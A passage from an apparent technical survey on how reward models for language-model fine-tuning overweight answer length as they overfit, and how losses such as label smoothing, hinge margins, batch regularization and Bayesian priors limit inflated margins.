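Differences between labelers could provide some information that more labels of the same kind cannot. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that the factors behind people's genuine preferences can be recovered even if nobody knows which cues are spurious. The proof assumes that each labeler's reward is linear in a set of hidden factors and that labelers vary enough in how they weigh them. Every labeler must also care about all the genuine factors, and no spurious factor may influence every labeler, so the method can't distinguish length from a genuine factor if everyone favors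 longer answers.

If developers can name the cue, the method of Ng and colleagues works under weaker assumptions and doesn't require labelers to differ. It then keeps only the hidden factors that are statistically independent of the cue. If the cue is length, the method would also discard any aspect of quality that tends to make answers longer, such as completeness.

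## Do overconfidence and repeated passes over the data inflate the weight on a cue?

Memorizing training labels can inflate a reward model's weight on length, because the usual loss keeps falling as the score gap between preferred and rejected answers grows. Much of this inflation probably affects every cue about equally, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged but weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward in reinforcement learning. The evidence that it also increases the weight on style relative to correctness comes mainly from one study of a regularized loss. No published study seems to have measured how reliance on length changes with each pass over the data.

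### Why larger margins always lower the loss

Suppose a reward model trains on ten similar pairs, and the longer answer won seven of them. If the model can't tell the pairs apart, its loss is lowest when it scores the longer answer ln(7/3), or about 0.85, above the shorter one, which corresponds to a 70% chance of winning. The average loss is then 0.61. But a large network can usually tell the pairs apart, perhaps by an odd phrase in each, and give every winner the higher score. The loss per pair is then 0.31 at a margin of 1, 0.05 at 3 and 0.002 at 6. It keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin is best, even though people choose the longer answer only 70% of the time.

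Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show that a single comparison can make a reward model overconfident. In their example, option A is truly worth 1 point and options B and C are worth 0. People compare A with B 1,000 times and A with C only once. C has a 27% chance of winning that one comparison, and if it does, the best-fitting score for C is infinitely far above A's. A language model trained on these scores would learn to choose C.

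With enough comparisons of every pair, the fitted scores approach the true ones. But most answers in preference data are like option C, so margins stay reasonable only because the model relies on features that many answers share and because training stops early.

### How memorized labels inflate a general rule

Memorizing a label affects new pairs only if it also changes something the model applies to them. For example, suppose the model's margin for the longer answer in each of the ten pairs is the sum of a shared weight for being longer and a weight that applies to that pair alone. All weights start at zero and change in small steps. On a new pair, only the shared weight counts.

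| Average probability given to the training labels | Shared weight on length | Predicted chance that the longer answer wins a new pair |
|---|---|---|
| 58% (no memorizing) | 0.85 | 70% |
| 84% | 1.0 | 73% |
| 96% | 1.5 | 82% |
| 99% | 2.0 | 88% |

The shared weight first settles near its correct value. As the model memorizes the labels, the weight grows again, because the seven pairs in which the longer answer won keep pushing it up, while pair-specific weights cancel its effect on the three exceptions. By the time the model predicts every training label with near certainty, it gives the longer answer an 88% chance of winning, when the correct figure is 70%.

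Memorizing training pairs doesn't have to exaggerate a cue. If people prefer the longer answer in 70% of pairs, a model that scored each new pair like the most similar training pair would confidently favor the longer answer 70% of the time and the shorter one 30% of the time. Its average prediction for the longer answer would be about right, but it would pick the preferred answer only 58% of the time, compared with 70% for a model that always picked the longer one.

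### Inflating every margin, or only one cue's

Inflating the weight on one cue can change which answer scores higher, whereas multiplying every margin by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged. The example above mostly does the latter. Take the two unrelated cues from earlier, length and quality, which predict 56% and 70% of the labels, and suppose the answers in every pair differ by one unit on each. The correct weights are about 0.24 and 0.85. If the model memorizes many pairs until each has a margin of M, the weights approach 0.12M and 0.40M. At M = 5 they are 0.6 and 2.0, each about two and a half times too large, so their ratio has hardly changed.

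The ratio does change if the network represents quality only faintly. Suppose quality matters in only 100 pairs, and the network's representations of the two answers differ a tenth as much in quality as in length. The shared weight for quality then reaches only about half the size it otherwise would, because pair-specific weights fit the rest of the preference. Length still gets its full inflated weight, so on new pairs it counts for about twice as much relative to quality as it otherwise would. This calculation is for a simple model, but it is consistent with the earlier finding that reward models learn little from pairs with similar internal representations.

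Inflating all scores equally still matters in reinforcement learning, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the strength $\beta$ of the KL penalty. In the earlier calculation, a 0.23-point advantage multiplied the odds of a long answer by about 300. Doubling that advantage would multiply the odds by about 100,000.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* rescaled the reward so that its variance over the starting model's answers was 1, and in some runs also adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a chosen KL divergence. Either step removes a uniform change in scale, but neither corrects a score that gives length too much weight relative to quality.

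Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, so any transformation of its scores that preserves the ranking is harmless. This is true for best-of-n sampling but not for reinforcement learning with a fixed KL penalty.

### Where the one-epoch rule comes from

An early paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained its reward model for a single epoch to avoid overfitting to a small amount of human data. When it collected more labels during reinforcement learning, it retrained the reward model from the original language model each time, again with one pass through all the labels.

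In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues gave the better-known justification for training a reward model for only one epoch. They found that training for several epochs quickly overfitted the model and clearly worsened its loss on held-out data, while changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference. They also put all the comparisons from one ranking into the same batch, so each answer was used in only one update per epoch.

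Held-out loss can rise without the model getting worse at picking the preferred answer. Suppose the model picks correctly 70% of the time and always scores its pick 0.85 above the other answer. The average loss is 0.61. Doubling that margin raises the loss to 0.68, almost the 0.69 of a model that gives every answer a 50% chance, and tripling it raises the loss to 0.84. Accuracy stays at 70% throughout. Developers who stop training when held-out accuracy stops improving, as Singhal and colleagues did, could therefore miss a large increase in overconfidence.

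Later reports disagree about how harmful extra epochs are:

- *Command A* (2025), a report on the company Cohere's language model of that name, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when reward models saw the same data a second time. The developers instead trained for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality pairs, then on about 350,000 better ones.
- As noted earlier, Verhoeven and colleagues' models lost accuracy after the first epoch, while Singhal and colleagues' held up through five. Some of Singhal and colleagues' changes to the training data also needed longer training than usual.
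- Malik and colleagues list several reward models that did well with two or more epochs, and tried one, two and three epochs for their own.

These teams used different datasets, model sizes and learning rates, so the number of epochs alone is a poor measure of how much a model has memorized. Held-out loss also doesn't reliably predict what happens when answers are optimized against a model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trained small reward models for five epochs and then optimized answers against them. Some models with lower held-out loss led to answers that scored well but were worse, while the model with the highest loss did not.

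None of these studies reports a reward model's reliance on length after each epoch. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* plots reward against length at several training steps, but the curves follow the small network as it learns to imitate a reward model whose training has paused, so they don't show the reward model's preference for length growing. That reward model had trained for only one epoch and already did much better when the longer answer was preferred, so a strong reliance on length doesn't require repeated passes.

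### Overconfidence within a single epoch

Margins can also become too large during the first pass. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) tracked the last layer's weights and the network's internal values separately. The size of the weights stayed close to 1 during training, but the distance between the internal values of the preferred and rejected answers grew steadily over one epoch and varied more and more between pairs. The network was raising its margins by pushing the two answers' internal values apart.

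To see how this affected new data, they trained new reward models on the preferences of ArmoRM, an existing reward model that stood in for people. The new models ranked answers to unfamiliar prompts fairly well. With the ordinary loss, one model's rank agreement with ArmoRM (Kendall's τ, where 1 is a perfect match) fell from 0.705 on answers from the chatbots used in training to 0.587 on answers from chatbots it had never seen. This suggests the reward models had learned features of particular chatbots' writing, though the test didn't measure length.

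Hong and colleagues' remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization (BSR), adds a penalty to the loss for each batch of $|B|$ pairs:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i}\big(r_{\text{chosen},i}+r_{\text{rejected},i}\big)\right)^{2}.$$

It is not obvious why this penalty should limit overconfidence. Raising the winner's score by 1 and lowering the loser's by 1 leaves their sum unchanged, so the penalty doesn't act on margins directly. The paper also gives a gradient proportional to each answer's own score. That gradient belongs to a different penalty, one on the square of each score, which would shrink margins. The two formulas don't match, so the reason for the results is uncertain.

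Hong and colleagues tested 8-billion-parameter models on RM-Bench, where the more elaborate answer is wrong in Hard comparisons and right in Easy ones.

| Penalty strength λ | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary loss) | 88.4% | 74.0% | 47.8% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 87.4% | 74.3% | 47.9% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 85.0% | 73.5% | 52.1% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 81.9% | 72.5% | 55.7% | 70.0% |

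A uniform change in margins could not alter any of these numbers, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. The strongest penalty cut the gap between Easy and Hard from 41 points to 26, while accuracy with matched styles fell slightly. The model seems to have given style less weight without getting better at detecting errors. This supports the idea that unregularized training gives style too much weight relative to correctness, but the evidence comes from one benchmark and one run per setting. The first row is a published model that another team trained, so other training details may differ.

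Hong and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, once with the ordinary reward model and once with the regularized one (λ = 0.001). Average answer length changed little with the ordinary reward, from 2,247 to 2,180, but fell to 1,337 with the regularized one. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 8.4% with the ordinary reward and 9.0% with the regularized one. The paper's 7% gain is relative; the difference is 0.6 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance on about 800 prompts. Training with the ordinary reward had not made answers longer, so the shorter answers don't show that regularization removed an exaggerated preference for length.

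### What the remedies do to margins

Several other methods keep margins from growing without limit. Some would also change the weight on a weak cue that the model had learned correctly. The table gives the best margin under each loss in two cases. In the first, the model can detect only which answer is longer, and the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time, as in WebGPT. In the second, the model has memorized a single pair.

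| Loss | Longer answer wins 55.7% of the time | One memorized pair |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 0.23 | no limit |
| Label smoothing, with 90% instead of 100% as the target | 0.18 | 2.20 |
| Bradley–Terry with a required margin of 1 | 0.42 | no limit |
| Hinge loss with a required margin of 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bayesian fit with a uniform prior | 0.08 | 0.69 |

**Label smoothing** replaces the hard label with a probability slightly below 100%. In the example of ten pairs, a 90% target stops each memorized margin at 2.20, and the shared weight on length ends at 0.80, close to the correct 0.85. *Command A* used a 99.9% target for its most reliable labels. That allows margins of up to 6.9, and the shared weight in the example could then reach 2.5, so smoothing this light would not prevent the inflation. *Command A* also used 50% for reliable ties and derived some other labels from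 the strength of people's preferences, which gives more information about how large a margin should be than a constant target does.

Zhu and colleagues' method, Iterative Data Smoothing, trains the model and, after each epoch, replaces hard labels with softer ones based on the model's predictions. In theory, options that people have compared many times keep their true preference rates, while a single surprising result has little effect. The method improved reward training in simulated choices and neural networks. But if the model gives length too much weight after the first epoch, the new labels will contain the same error.

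Margin-aware losses, like Llama 2's, require the winner to lead by a set amount. The table shows that such a loss can exaggerate a weak cue even without memorization. Requiring a lead of 1 nearly doubles the best margin for length, from 0.23 to 0.42, so a model that reaches the best margin predicts that people choose the longer answer 60% of the time instead of 55.7%. The hinge loss stops increasing the winner's lead once it reaches the required amount. This limits memorization, but it gives the longer answer a 1-point lead whether it wins 55.7% or 95% of the time.

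Hong and colleagues compared losses like these in their tests against ArmoRM. The hinge loss, which limits margins, sometimes beat the ordinary loss on answers from unseen chatbots. A loss that pushed margins up further did worse than the ordinary one. Another loss discarded the size of the margins by dividing each one by the size of the two scores, which caps the predicted probability at about 80%. It did worse on every test.

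Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, use a different kind of margin to train reward models for chatbots that play fictional characters. Their loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}-M\big),$$

where M is how much more probable the preferred reply is than the rejected one, on a log scale, according to the reward model's own word predictions. Unlike Llama 2's margin, M is negative when the model finds the rejected reply more probable. For fixed word predictions, the loss is therefore equivalent to ordinary Bradley–Terry training with the log-probability of the reply added to its score. As the paper writes it, this log-probability is a sum over all the words, so a longer reply usually has a lower one, and the method would tend to penalize length. An average per word would have no such effect. The full method, which also adds unlabeled data, ranked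 replies 13% better than ordinary training, but Fang and colleagues didn't test its effect on length.

**Bayesian fitting** starts from a prior belief about how often people prefer each answer, so one comparison can't justify certainty. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) proves that with such a prior the best predicted probability is always below 100%. If the prior treats every preference rate as equally likely and has full weight, one comparison gives the preferred answer a predicted probability of 67%, or a margin of 0.69. With a tenth of that weight, the probability rises to 92%. A strong prior also shrinks the weight on cues that the model has measured well, as the 0.08 in the table shows. The paper's main experiments tested whether the model could adapt to example comparisons in its input, and adding these examples raised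 its RM-Bench accuracy from 60.5% to 70.8%. The experiments don't show whether the prior reduces reliance on length.

**Ordinal regression** predicts a grade instead of the winner of a pair. Peng and colleagues trained WildReward to predict which of four levels of satisfaction a user's next message expressed. Its score is the expected level, from 1 to 4, so the scores of two answers differ by at most 3 points. They measured calibration on RM-Bench's Normal comparisons, after using half of the data to fit a formula that converts score differences into probabilities. The average gap between predicted confidence and actual accuracy was 2.8% for WildReward and 8.8% for ArmoRM. The fitting corrects any uniform inflation, so the result can't show whether either model's original margins were too large overall. It shows only that ArmoRM's score differences track accuracy less closely. WildReward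 also learned from different data, so its advantage may not come from ordinal regression.
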